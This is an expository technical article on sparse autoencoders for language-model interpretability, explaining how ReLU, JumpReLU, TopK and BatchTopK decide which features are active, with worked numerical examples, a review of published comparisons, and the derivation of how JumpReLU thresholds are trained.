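# Activation thresholds in sparse autoencoders and the prediction of which features switch on

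## Sparse autoencoders and what they are used for

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each activation, a long list of numbers with no evident meaning, as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry stands for something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a security flaw in code. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computation. Every sparse autoencoder needs a rule for deciding which dictionary entries count as present on a given input. Many current designs use a threshold, so that an entry contributes its full score if it clears the threshold, even narrowly, and nothing otherwise.

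### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which has hundreds of coordinates in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the step for layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out normalisation:

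$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added. Because later layers only add to the sum, a vector that a researcher inserts at layer 10 is still there at layers 11 and 12, unless some layer cancels it.

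### Why single neurons are hard to read

Some neurons (single coordinates of an MLP's hidden layer) have a clear meaning, but many are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. There is even less reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to have its own meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that connects to it in the same way, would give a model with identical behaviour.

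The usual explanation is superposition. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but many more nearly perpendicular ones. A network that gives each concept its own direction can therefore store more concepts than it has dimensions, if only a few occur at once. The drawback is interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a measurement along one concept's direction also picks up part of any overlapping concept on the same input.

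Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models, and polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive inputs, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Minimizing the loss therefore favors the neuron with two meanings. Whether or not superposition occurs, neurons are a poor unit of analysis, so the natural next step is to look for directions in activation space.

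### Encoding and decoding

Sparse dictionary learning is the problem of finding a large set of directions such that each data point can be represented using only a few of them. Neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers worked on it in the 1990s. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to a one-layer language model. At about the same time, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to language models more generally. Both groups were motivated by polysemantic neurons.

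In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, the autoencoder takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ coordinates and works with $M$ dictionary entries, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. The encoder computes

$$\boldsymbol{\pi}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}, \qquad \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\boldsymbol{\pi}(\mathbf{x})),$$

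and the decoder turns the result back into a vector of the original size:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

A feature is one of the $M$ units. Its encoder direction is row $i$ of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$. The feature's pre-activation $\pi_i$ is the dot product of that row with $\mathbf{x}$, plus a bias. The activation function $\sigma$ turns the pre-activation into the feature's value $f_i$. In the early designs $\sigma$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ is column $i$ of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$, the vector that the feature contributes to the sum.

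A feature is active when its value is not zero. The active set is the set of features active on an input, and L0 is its size. Papers usually report L0 as an average over many inputs. The reconstruction error is the difference between the input and its reconstruction, $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and is usually measured by its squared length.

Researchers use the word "feature" for two different things. Bricken and colleagues use it for a unit of the autoencoder, while Barez and colleagues use it for something the network really represents. Many authors, including Shi and colleagues, call the units "latents" instead, because it remains to be shown that a unit matches something the network represents. If "feature" means the unit, "concept" is the better word for the idea that the unit may stand for.

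A two-dimensional example can be worked by hand. Suppose there are three features, one more than the number of dimensions. Each feature's encoder direction equals its decoder direction (real autoencoders usually learn the two separately), every encoder bias is −0.2, and the decoder bias is zero. The input is $\mathbf{x} = (2.0,\ 0.4)$.

| Feature | Direction | Pre-activation | Value after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
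| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | (−0.6, 0.8) | −1.2 + 0.32 − 0.2 = −1.08 | 0 |

Features 1 and 2 are active, so L0 is 2. The decoder returns $1.8\,(1,0) + 0.2\,(0,1) = (1.8,\ 0.2)$. The error is $(0.2,\ 0.2)$, with squared length 0.08. The 0.32 for feature 3 in the last row is interference from the second coordinate, which feature 2 already describes. It arises because the directions of features 2 and 3 overlap.

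Now suppose that one wanted a shorter description and dropped feature 2. L0 falls to 1, the reconstruction becomes $(1.8,\ 0)$, and the squared error rises from 0.08 to 0.20. Sparse autoencoders in general face this trade, and the usual training loss puts a price on it:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})).$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. In the second, $S$ penalises descriptions that use too much of the dictionary, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how heavily. If $S$ counts active features, the loss is $0.08 + 2\lambda$ with feature 2 and $0.20 + \lambda$ without it, so keeping feature 2 lowers the loss only when $\lambda$ is below 0.12. Early designs used the sum of the feature values (the L1 penalty) instead of the count, because a count gives gradient-based training no slope to follow. An autoencoder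 could lower this sum without changing its reconstruction by shrinking all its feature values and lengthening its decoder directions to match, so designers commonly fix every decoder direction at length one. Some later designs need no penalty, because their activation function limits how many features can be active.

Researchers have to choose $\lambda$ and $M$, because the data don't determine a right value for either. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In all three, the average number of active features (L0) was below 300, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Only a tiny fraction of the features is therefore active at once, and these features can miss a substantial part of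 the activation.

The encoder has to recover a long vector (the $M$ feature values) from a much shorter one, which is impossible without further assumptions. Sparsity makes it possible because few combinations of a handful of directions will fit a given activation well. Finding the best combination exactly is computationally hard, so a sparse autoencoder instead makes one pass through a matrix and a simple nonlinearity. Bricken and colleagues preferred this simple method partly because they worried that a stronger solver might extract features that the language model cannot use, since the model's own layers are about as simple as the encoder. With this method, a pre-activation is only an estimate of how strongly something is present, and it includes interference.

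### How a feature gets its label

Training does not name the directions it produces, so researchers name a feature by collecting the texts that activate it and looking for what they have in common. For each feature they discuss, Templeton and colleagues show examples from the 20 texts that activate it most strongly. For one feature in the largest dictionary, these are passages about the Golden Gate Bridge, so it is called the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Because any one feature is inactive on nearly all text, Templeton and colleagues treat inactivity as the default and activity as what needs explaining.

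People can't label millions of features by hand, so language models now do most of the labelling. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that runs 10 million tokens of text through the model being studied and records every feature's activity. A second language model then receives 40 excerpts per feature, each 32 tokens long, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and writes a short description. This costs about $200 per million features. Labels based only on the strongest examples tend to be specific but miss the weaker cases, while labels based on the whole range of strengths can be too vague to be useful.

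The pipeline also scores its labels. An older method asked a model to predict, from the label alone, how strongly the feature would respond at each token, and then correlated the predictions with the actual activations. Paulo and colleagues argue for a simpler test, in which a scoring model reads the label and a mixed batch of excerpts and picks out those on which the feature is active. They reason that because a feature is so rarely active, most of the variation lies in whether it is active at all. On this view, a label predicts whether the feature is active, and its accuracy depends on the rule that determines this as well as on the direction the feature has learned.

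Some features are easier to name by their effects. Paulo and colleagues mention one in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although the texts that activate it show no simple pattern. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to describe a feature from its decoder direction.

### Steering, ablation and clamping

People use labeled features to watch for a particular concept while a model runs, to trace how a model reaches an answer, and to compare a model before and after further training. They also use them to change what a model does through interventions, which are deliberate changes to the activations in the middle of a run. An intervention also tests a feature's label, because a label based on texts records only what the feature correlates with. If the Golden Gate Bridge feature really represents that concept, increasing its activation should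 make the model talk about the bridge.

Three interventions are common. For a feature $j$ they are:

- Steering adds a chosen multiple of the decoder direction: $\mathbf{x} \to \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_j$.
- Ablation removes the feature's present contribution: $\mathbf{x} \to \mathbf{x} - f_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_j$.
- Clamping forces the feature to a fixed value $c$: $\mathbf{x} \to \mathbf{x} + (c - f_j(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_j$.

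In the worked example, feature 1 has the value 1.8 and the activation is $(2.0,\ 0.4)$. Steering feature 1 with $\alpha = 1$ moves the activation to $(3.0,\ 0.4)$, ablating it gives $(0.2,\ 0.4)$, and clamping it at 1 gives $(1.2,\ 0.4)$. Ablation is the same as clamping at zero. A variant, mean-ablation, clamps the feature at a reference average instead. Usage varies here too. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses "steering" for what the list above calls clamping, and steering in the wider literature often adds a direction that doesn't come from an autoencoder, such as the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts.

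All three formulas edit the original activation and leave the reconstruction error in place. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) do the same in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* The alternative is to encode the activation, change the feature's value, decode, and pass on only the decoded vector. In the example, ablating feature 1 that way gives $(0,\ 0.2)$ instead of $(0.2,\ 0.4)$. This removes the error along with the feature, and an experimenter could easily mistake the effect of losing one for that of losing the other.

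Unlike steering, ablation and clamping use the encoder, because the size of the edit depends on the feature's current value. Ablating an inactive feature changes nothing, so whether an ablation has any effect depends on the rule that separates active features from inactive ones.

### When a cut-off decides

Bricken and colleagues expected a good dictionary, among other benefits, to let researchers change features in one layer to influence a later layer predictably. This requires predicting which features in the later layer will be active after the edit. With ReLU, a small prediction error does little damage, because a feature whose pre-activation is just above zero becomes active with a value close to zero. Many newer designs use a sharper cutoff. JumpReLU gives each feature a positive threshold $\theta$ and sets anything at or below it to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest pre-activations.

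With a threshold of 0.3, feature 2 in the example is inactive, because its pre-activation is only 0.2. Raising the second coordinate of $\mathbf{x}$ from 0.4 to 0.51, a shift of about a twentieth of the vector's length, increases the pre-activation to 0.31. The feature's value then jumps from 0 to 0.31, whereas under ReLU it would have risen from 0.2 to 0.31. If real features are often this close to their thresholds, it is unclear how much we learn about an input from knowing that a feature is active, and how well anyone could predict which features will be active after an intervention that shifts thousands of pre-activations at once.

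## Four ways to decide which features are active

Sparse autoencoders commonly use one of four activation functions: ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK or BatchTopK. These functions differ in where the cut-off lies and in whether a feature's value grows smoothly from zero at the cut-off or jumps to a larger number.

### ReLU and shrinkage

ReLU has the simplest rule:

$$f_i = \max(0,\ \pi_i).$$

The cut-off is zero for every feature on every input, and there is no jump.

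The L1 penalty, which early designs used to keep the active set small, has a side effect that researchers call shrinkage: it makes feature values too low. Take an autoencoder with a single feature, a decoder direction of length one and no decoder bias, and give it an input that lies along that direction with length $x$. If the feature takes the value $f$, the loss is

$$(x - f)^2 + \lambda f,$$

which is smallest at $f = x - \lambda/2$. The best value is therefore too low by $\lambda/2$, even though the autoencoder could reconstruct the input perfectly. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the case $x = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, where the autoencoder returns ½. For any input shorter than $\lambda/2$ the best value is zero. So the L1 penalty does create a cut-off of a kind, but it subtracts the same amount from everything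 that survives.

The same paper measures shrinkage in trained autoencoders by finding how much the reconstructions must be rescaled to best fit the original activations. On a one-layer language model, the reconstructions of ReLU autoencoders were too small, and the shortfall grew with $\lambda$.

### The case for a separate threshold

ReLU would have a problem even without the L1 penalty, because the encoder bias determines both which pre-activations fall below zero and the point from which ReLU measures the feature's strength.

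Suppose a feature has a pre-activation of 2.0 when its concept is strongly present and 1.0 when it is weakly present. When the concept is absent, interference from other concepts makes the pre-activation vary between −0.5 and 0.4. ReLU therefore produces false positives on many of these inputs. Lowering the bias by 0.4 removes these false positives, but it also reduces 2.0 to 1.6 and 1.0 to 0.6. A longer decoder direction can't restore both values, because it scales them by the same factor. A factor of 1.25 brings 1.6 back to 2.0 but raises 0.6 only to 0.75.

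*Jumping Ahead* uses a picture of this kind to argue for JumpReLU, which adds a second number, the threshold, that can reject everything up to 0.4 and leave 2.0 and 1.0 unchanged. The argument holds only if the two groups of pre-activations barely overlap. If interference often pushed the pre-activation up to 1.0, no threshold would separate the groups, and any choice of threshold would trade false positives against missed cases.

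### From Gated autoencoders to JumpReLU

The Gated autoencoder, which a largely overlapping team at Google DeepMind published a few months before JumpReLU, gives the two jobs to two separate parts of the encoder:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbb{1}\big[\mathbf{W}_{\text{gate}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{gate}} > 0\big] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{W}_{\text{mag}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{mag}}\big).$$

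The first factor, the gate, is 1 or 0 for each feature. The second factor gives the feature's strength, and $\odot$ means the two are multiplied feature by feature. The L1 penalty is still used in training, but it applies only to the gate's scores, so it no longer pushes the strengths down.

Two full encoders would be expensive, so the two parts share their encoder directions. Each row of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{mag}}$ is the matching row of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{gate}}$ times a positive factor $e^{r_i}$. A little algebra then shows that the gate opens exactly when the feature's strength score exceeds

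$$\theta_i = b_{\text{mag},i} - e^{r_i}\, b_{\text{gate},i}.$$

For instance, if $r_i = 0$, $b_{\text{mag},i} = 0.1$ and $b_{\text{gate},i} = -0.3$, the feature is active when its score exceeds 0.4. A Gated autoencoder with shared directions is therefore an ordinary encoder followed by a threshold.

JumpReLU starts from that threshold and drops the gate:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} \pi_i & \text{if } \pi_i > \theta_i, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

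The threshold $\theta_i$ is a positive number that training sets separately for each feature and that stays the same on every input. The output jumps from zero to $\theta_i$ at the threshold, so a feature never takes a value in between. The function appears in earlier papers under the names TRec and ProLU. *Jumping Ahead* adds a way to train it with a penalty on the number of active features. This penalty is the same for a feature with a value of 5 as for one with a value of 1, which removes the cause of shrinkage. Neither the count of active features nor the jump at the threshold has a useful gradient, so training has to approximate one.

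Correcting shrinkage explains little of these designs' success, though it was an argument for them. In the Gated paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues took a trained ReLU autoencoder, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and trained only a rescaling and a shift for each feature. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the Gated autoencoder. Most of the gain seems to come from the better directions an autoencoder learns when it can reject weak scores without distorting strong ones.

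The jump has costs. The Gated paper returns to the worry about encoders that find more than the language model can use, because the model's own layers contain no steps. Its tests on held-out data showed no sign of this, though they did not check whether the features play a causal role in the model. Steps also cause trouble for methods that estimate a feature's effect by adding up many small changes along a path. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) runs into a related difficulty when it computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on how unfaithful an autoencoder is to its model. The bounds lie further apart for Google's JumpReLU autoencoders than for a smooth transcoder of similar size on GPT-2, and the paper attributes this to the jump. (A transcoder is a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single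 activation.)

Those JumpReLU autoencoders belong to Gemma Scope, a public suite that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* plots their thresholds for the 2-billion-parameter model, which seem to rise from the early layers to the late ones. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that the size of the raw activations can differ between layers and sites by several orders of magnitude. The same threshold is stricter where activations are smaller, so higher thresholds in later layers need not mean that those autoencoders are stricter.

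### Cut-offs by rank

TopK has no threshold at all. It keeps a fixed number $k$ of features on every input:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} \pi_i & \text{if } \pi_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest pre-activations on this input,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A feature is active only if its pre-activation exceeds the largest pre-activation among the features that are not selected. This threshold depends on the pre-activations of all the other features, so it changes from input to input. When a feature crosses it, its output jumps from zero to roughly the pre-activation of the feature it displaces.

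The TopK method dates from 2013. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to large language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), and trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. The training loss has only the reconstruction error and a small term that revives features that have stopped activating. Without the L1 penalty there should be no shrinkage. To check this, they fixed the set of active features on each input and searched for the feature values that gave the best reconstruction. The search raised the values on average for ReLU autoencoders, but had no consistent upward or downward effect for TopK autoencoders. The improved values closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK, which agrees with the frozen-directions experiment in the Gated paper.

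TopK's weakness is that it gives every token exactly $k$ features, however much or little there is to describe. Gao and colleagues considered this probably suboptimal and wanted to hold only the average number of features per token constant.

BatchTopK, described by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, pools the pre-activations of a batch of $n$ inputs and keeps the $n \times k$ largest. The average number of active features per input is then $k$, but single inputs can have more or fewer. In one of the paper's autoencoders, some inputs had a single active feature and others had more than 80. The inputs with very few were mostly the marker that opens each text, which carries almost no information. TopK would still have activated $k$ features on it.

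*Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference between the two rules in terms of Lagrange multipliers, which act here as the penalty for each additional active feature, much like $\lambda$ in the training loss. TopK implies a separate multiplier for each input, low where $k$ features are plenty and high where they are too few. BatchTopK implies one multiplier for the whole batch. JumpReLU, when trained with a penalty on the number of active features, also has a single multiplier. In practice, a researcher training with JumpReLU sets the multiplier and finds out what L0 results, while BatchTopK lets them set the average L0 directly, which then determines the multiplier.

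A rule that compares inputs with each other is awkward once training is over, because a feature's activity on one sentence would depend on which other sentences happened to be in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to JumpReLU at inference (when the finished autoencoder is in use), with one threshold for all features:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{X}}\big[\min\{\, f_{ij}(\mathbf{X}) \mid f_{ij}(\mathbf{X}) > 0 \,\}\big].$$

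Here $f_{ij}(\mathbf{X})$ is the value of feature $j$ on input $i$ of the batch $\mathbf{X}$. The formula averages the smallest value kept in each batch across a number of batches. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which uses BatchTopK throughout, calls the thresholded form equivalent to the training rule, but the two match only on average because the cut-off in any single batch lies a little above or below $\theta$. With the batches of 4,096 that Bussmann and colleagues used and $k = 32$, the training rule keeps about 131,000 values per batch, so the smallest probably varies little between ordinary batches.

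Unlike in a trained JumpReLU autoencoder, the threshold here is the same for every feature. If all decoder directions have length one, every active feature contributes a vector of length at least $\theta$ to the reconstruction. JumpReLU training can instead set a low threshold for a concept that matters even when faint, and a high one for a feature that picks up a lot of interference.

### One set of scores under each rule

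In this example, four features, A to D, have pre-activations of 2.10, 1.05, 0.98 and 0.20 on one input. Every JumpReLU threshold is 1.0, $k$ is 2, and the BatchTopK threshold at inference is also 1.0. To show BatchTopK in training, we add a second input to the batch, with pre-activations of 1.40, 1.20, 1.10 and 0.10. The table gives the feature values on the first input.

| Rule | Score to beat | A | B | C | D | L0 |
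|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 2.10 | 1.05 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 4 |
| ReLU, all biases lowered by 1.0 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| JumpReLU | 1.0, set per feature | 2.10 | 1.05 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TopK | 0.98, the third-highest score | 2.10 | 1.05 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| BatchTopK in training | 1.05, the fifth-highest in the batch | 2.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BatchTopK at inference | 1.0, shared by all features | 2.10 | 1.05 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

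A Gated autoencoder with shared directions and thresholds of 1.0 would give the same row as JumpReLU.

The second row shows the effect of imitating a threshold with ReLU. The active set is the same as under JumpReLU, but A loses almost half its value and B more than nine-tenths. If the four decoder directions are perpendicular and the pre-activations are the true strengths, the squared error is 1.00 with JumpReLU and 3.00 with the lowered ReLU.

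JumpReLU and TopK select the same features here only because exactly two features score above 1.0. On the second input, three features score above 1.0, so JumpReLU would keep all three and TopK would drop the one at 1.10. In training, BatchTopK sets B to zero even though B scores above 1.0, because three features on the second input score higher and take three of the four places.

C's score is only 0.07 below B's, yet B contributes its full 1.05 and C contributes nothing. Nearly all of JumpReLU's squared error in this example comes from leaving out C.

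### What the 2024 comparisons found

Most of the evidence on which function works best dates from 2024. Gao and colleagues compared several on GPT-2 small. For a given L0, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU and ProLU and about as well as Gated. TopK also beat all three when the researchers replaced the original activations with the reconstructions and measured how much worse the language model predicted the next token.

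They also tested changing the rule after training, by replacing TopK in a trained autoencoder with a single fixed threshold for all features and varying the threshold to get different average values of L0. As long as the average stayed below the $k$ used in training, the threshold reconstructed activations as well as TopK with the same average number of features. Above that, it did worse. TopK itself also got worse when they raised $k$ well past its training value, which they interpreted as a kind of overfitting to $k$. Training with $k$ and $4k$ at once, with the loss for $4k$ added at one-eighth weight, made the two rules perform nearly the same at every average L0, but made results at $k$ itself slightly worse.

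The swap also worked for ReLU autoencoders, which can get some of the benefit of a threshold without being trained with one. In some cases it was better to train with a weak L1 penalty and add a threshold afterwards than to train with a penalty strong enough to reach the same sparsity. The Gated paper similarly notes that pruning a ReLU autoencoder's many weakly active features might close some of the gap to the newer designs.

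The swap test measured reconstruction error, so it doesn't show how closely the two rules agree about which features are active. Two rules can have the same average L0 and average error while choosing different active sets on many inputs, as the second input in the example shows.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU with Gated and TopK on Gemma 2 9B. They trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features at three depths, on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention and MLP layers, using 8 billion tokens for each. At equal L0, JumpReLU disturbed the language model's predictions less than Gated did, and about as much as TopK or slightly less. It also takes less compute to train than TopK, which has to at least partly sort the scores. Human raters found the features of all three about equally interpretable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call JumpReLU "a mild improvement",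 which seems fair for results from one language model.

One drawback of JumpReLU is that it, like TopK, produced more features that are active on over 10% of tokens than Gated did. Such features tend to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or under 80 features, but because each is active so often, they make up a larger share of a typical active set than of the dictionary.

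Later in 2024, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK beat TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. It also beat JumpReLU at every sparsity level on GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK always reconstructed activations more accurately than JumpReLU, but it disturbed the model's predictions less only at $k = 16$. JumpReLU disturbed them less at 32 and 64. The comparison covered one layer from each model and used an eighth of the training tokens in *Jumping Ahead*, which is too little evidence to rank BatchTopK and JumpReLU.

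Bussmann and colleagues also object that *Jumping Ahead* sometimes compares autoencoders whose L0 differs considerably, because JumpReLU does not let researchers set L0 exactly. The objection applies to comparisons, such as the human ratings, for which Rajamanoharan and colleagues picked the autoencoder nearest to a desired L0. It does not affect their main result, which is based on whole curves of fidelity against L0.

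### What researchers use now

The large releases of 2025 and 2026 mostly use a hard cut-off, but not the same one. Google DeepMind stayed with JumpReLU. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with dictionaries of up to about a million features, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms that all its models are JumpReLU. McDougall and colleagues trained them with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from a target L0, with targets between 10 and 150. This makes it possible to aim for a chosen L0 with JumpReLU too, which removes much of BatchTopK's advantage in convenience. The main complaint about JumpReLU in 2024 was that some features were active too often. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on such features, and report that an aggressive version of it eliminated all features active on more than 10% of tokens.

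Anthropic also uses JumpReLU but trains it differently. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), each feature has a trainable number $t$ and a threshold of $e^t$, which is always positive. The sparsity penalty follows a tanh curve that rises with the feature's value and then levels off, so it is a compromise between penalizing the sum of the feature values and penalizing their count. It pushes weak features towards zero and hardly affects strong ones, so it should cause much less shrinkage than L1.

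In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use JumpReLU and a penalty of the same form in cross-layer transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million features. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. To trace how the model reaches an answer, they hold the attention patterns and the normalisation fixed. Every pre-activation is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, the input tokens and the reconstruction errors. The activation function is the only nonlinear step left, so in this simplified model only the threshold can make a feature respond out of proportion to its inputs.

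Two suites of sparse autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen3 models use different rules. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the Qwen Team, uses TopK with $k$ set to 50 or 100, on seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. A month later, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also from Alibaba, presented JumpReLU autoencoders for the 1.7-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. BatchTopK also remains in use, for example in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, and Barez and colleagues describe BatchTopK's switch to a global threshold as the standard procedure.

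On the available evidence, JumpReLU and BatchTopK reconstruct about equally well, TopK is close behind, and plain ReLU with an L1 penalty is clearly worse, but it isn't settled which function is best. McDougall and colleagues justify JumpReLU by citing earlier evidence of a "slight Pareto improvement", meaning somewhat better reconstruction at the same sparsity, and He and colleagues give the same reason. Neither group repeated the comparison, so the choice still depends on the results from Gemma 2 9B. McDougall and colleagues also say they are now less excited about research into new autoencoder designs than about applying the ones they have.

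The choice of rule has more effect on what it means for a feature to be active. At inference, JumpReLU and BatchTopK both count a feature as active if its score passes a fixed threshold. A TopK autoencoder counts it as active if fewer than $k$ other features score higher. *Qwen-Scope* uses the set of features active at a prompt's last token to represent what a benchmark question tests, and compares benchmarks by how much their sets overlap. With $k = 50$, every question activates 50 features at that token, whether it calls for 10 or for 200, so the lowest-ranked features on a simple question may be active only because the rule requires 50.

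## How a threshold is learned

A JumpReLU autoencoder starts with the same threshold for every feature, then adjusts each one separately during training. Training usually adjusts a parameter by computing its gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as the parameter increases, and moving the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. This method fails for thresholds because, on any one input, a slight change in a threshold almost always leaves the loss unchanged.

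Suppose an autoencoder has a single feature with a decoder direction of length one, and the input lies along that direction with length 0.25. The encoder correctly computes a pre-activation of 0.25, and the penalty $\lambda$ for an active feature is 0.04. If the threshold is below 0.25, the feature is active, the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is 0.04. If the threshold is higher, the feature is inactive and the loss is the squared error, 0.0625. The loss is constant on each side of the jump at 0.25, so its gradient with respect to the threshold is zero there and gradient descent can't adjust the threshold.

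The average loss over many inputs has a usable gradient with respect to the threshold, even though no single input's loss does. Suppose a feature's pre-activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over 1,000 inputs, and its threshold is 0.30. Raising the threshold to 0.31 switches the feature off on about ten inputs. On each of them, the squared error grows by about 0.09 and the penalty falls by 0.04, so the total loss rises by about 0.5, or 0.0005 per input. Dividing by the step of 0.01 gives a slope of about 0.05. The slope is positive, so lowering the threshold slightly would reduce the average loss.

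### The gradient of the average loss

Rajamanoharan and colleagues worked out this slope in general. For feature $i$ it is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial\theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_i(\mathbf{x}) \,\big|\, \pi_i(\mathbf{x})=\theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i).$$

The last factor, $p_i(\theta_i)$, is the density of the feature's pre-activations at the threshold. It measures how many inputs a small change in the threshold would affect, so it also bears on how easily the feature flips. The bracket gives the average effect on each of those inputs. Switching the feature off removes a penalty of $\lambda$ but loses $I_i$, the amount by which the feature was reducing the squared error. This amount is $2\theta_i$ times the dot product of the feature's decoder direction with the reconstruction error. The expectation averages $I_i$ over only the inputs whose pre-activation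 lies exactly at the threshold.

To see that $I_i$ is a gain, let $\mathbf{r}$ be whatever the decoder bias and the other active features leave unexplained. Adding feature $i$ with the value $\theta_i$ reduces the squared error by

$$\|\mathbf{r}\|^2 - \|\mathbf{r}-\theta_i\mathbf{d}_i\|^2 = 2\theta_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\big(\mathbf{r}-\tfrac12\theta_i\mathbf{d}_i\big).$$

This equals $I_i$ under the paper's convention that a feature exactly at its threshold counts as half active, so that $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ includes half of its contribution. In the example, $\mathbf{r}$ is $0.30\,\mathbf{d}$, the gain is 0.09 and the density is 1, which again gives a slope of 0.05.

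### The straight-through estimator

Training uses one batch of inputs at a time, and almost no input has a pre-activation exactly at the threshold, so the threshold has to be learned from inputs that come close. Rajamanoharan and colleagues do this with a straight-through estimator, which keeps the step when the autoencoder computes its output but substitutes an invented slope when it computes gradients. The name dates from 2013, but the idea is older. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that even the learning rule of the perceptron, an early neural network, fits the description.

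The invented slopes apply only when the feature's pre-activation lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of the threshold:

$$\frac{\eth f_i}{\eth\theta_i} = -\frac{\theta_i}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \frac{\eth n_i}{\eth\theta_i} = -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

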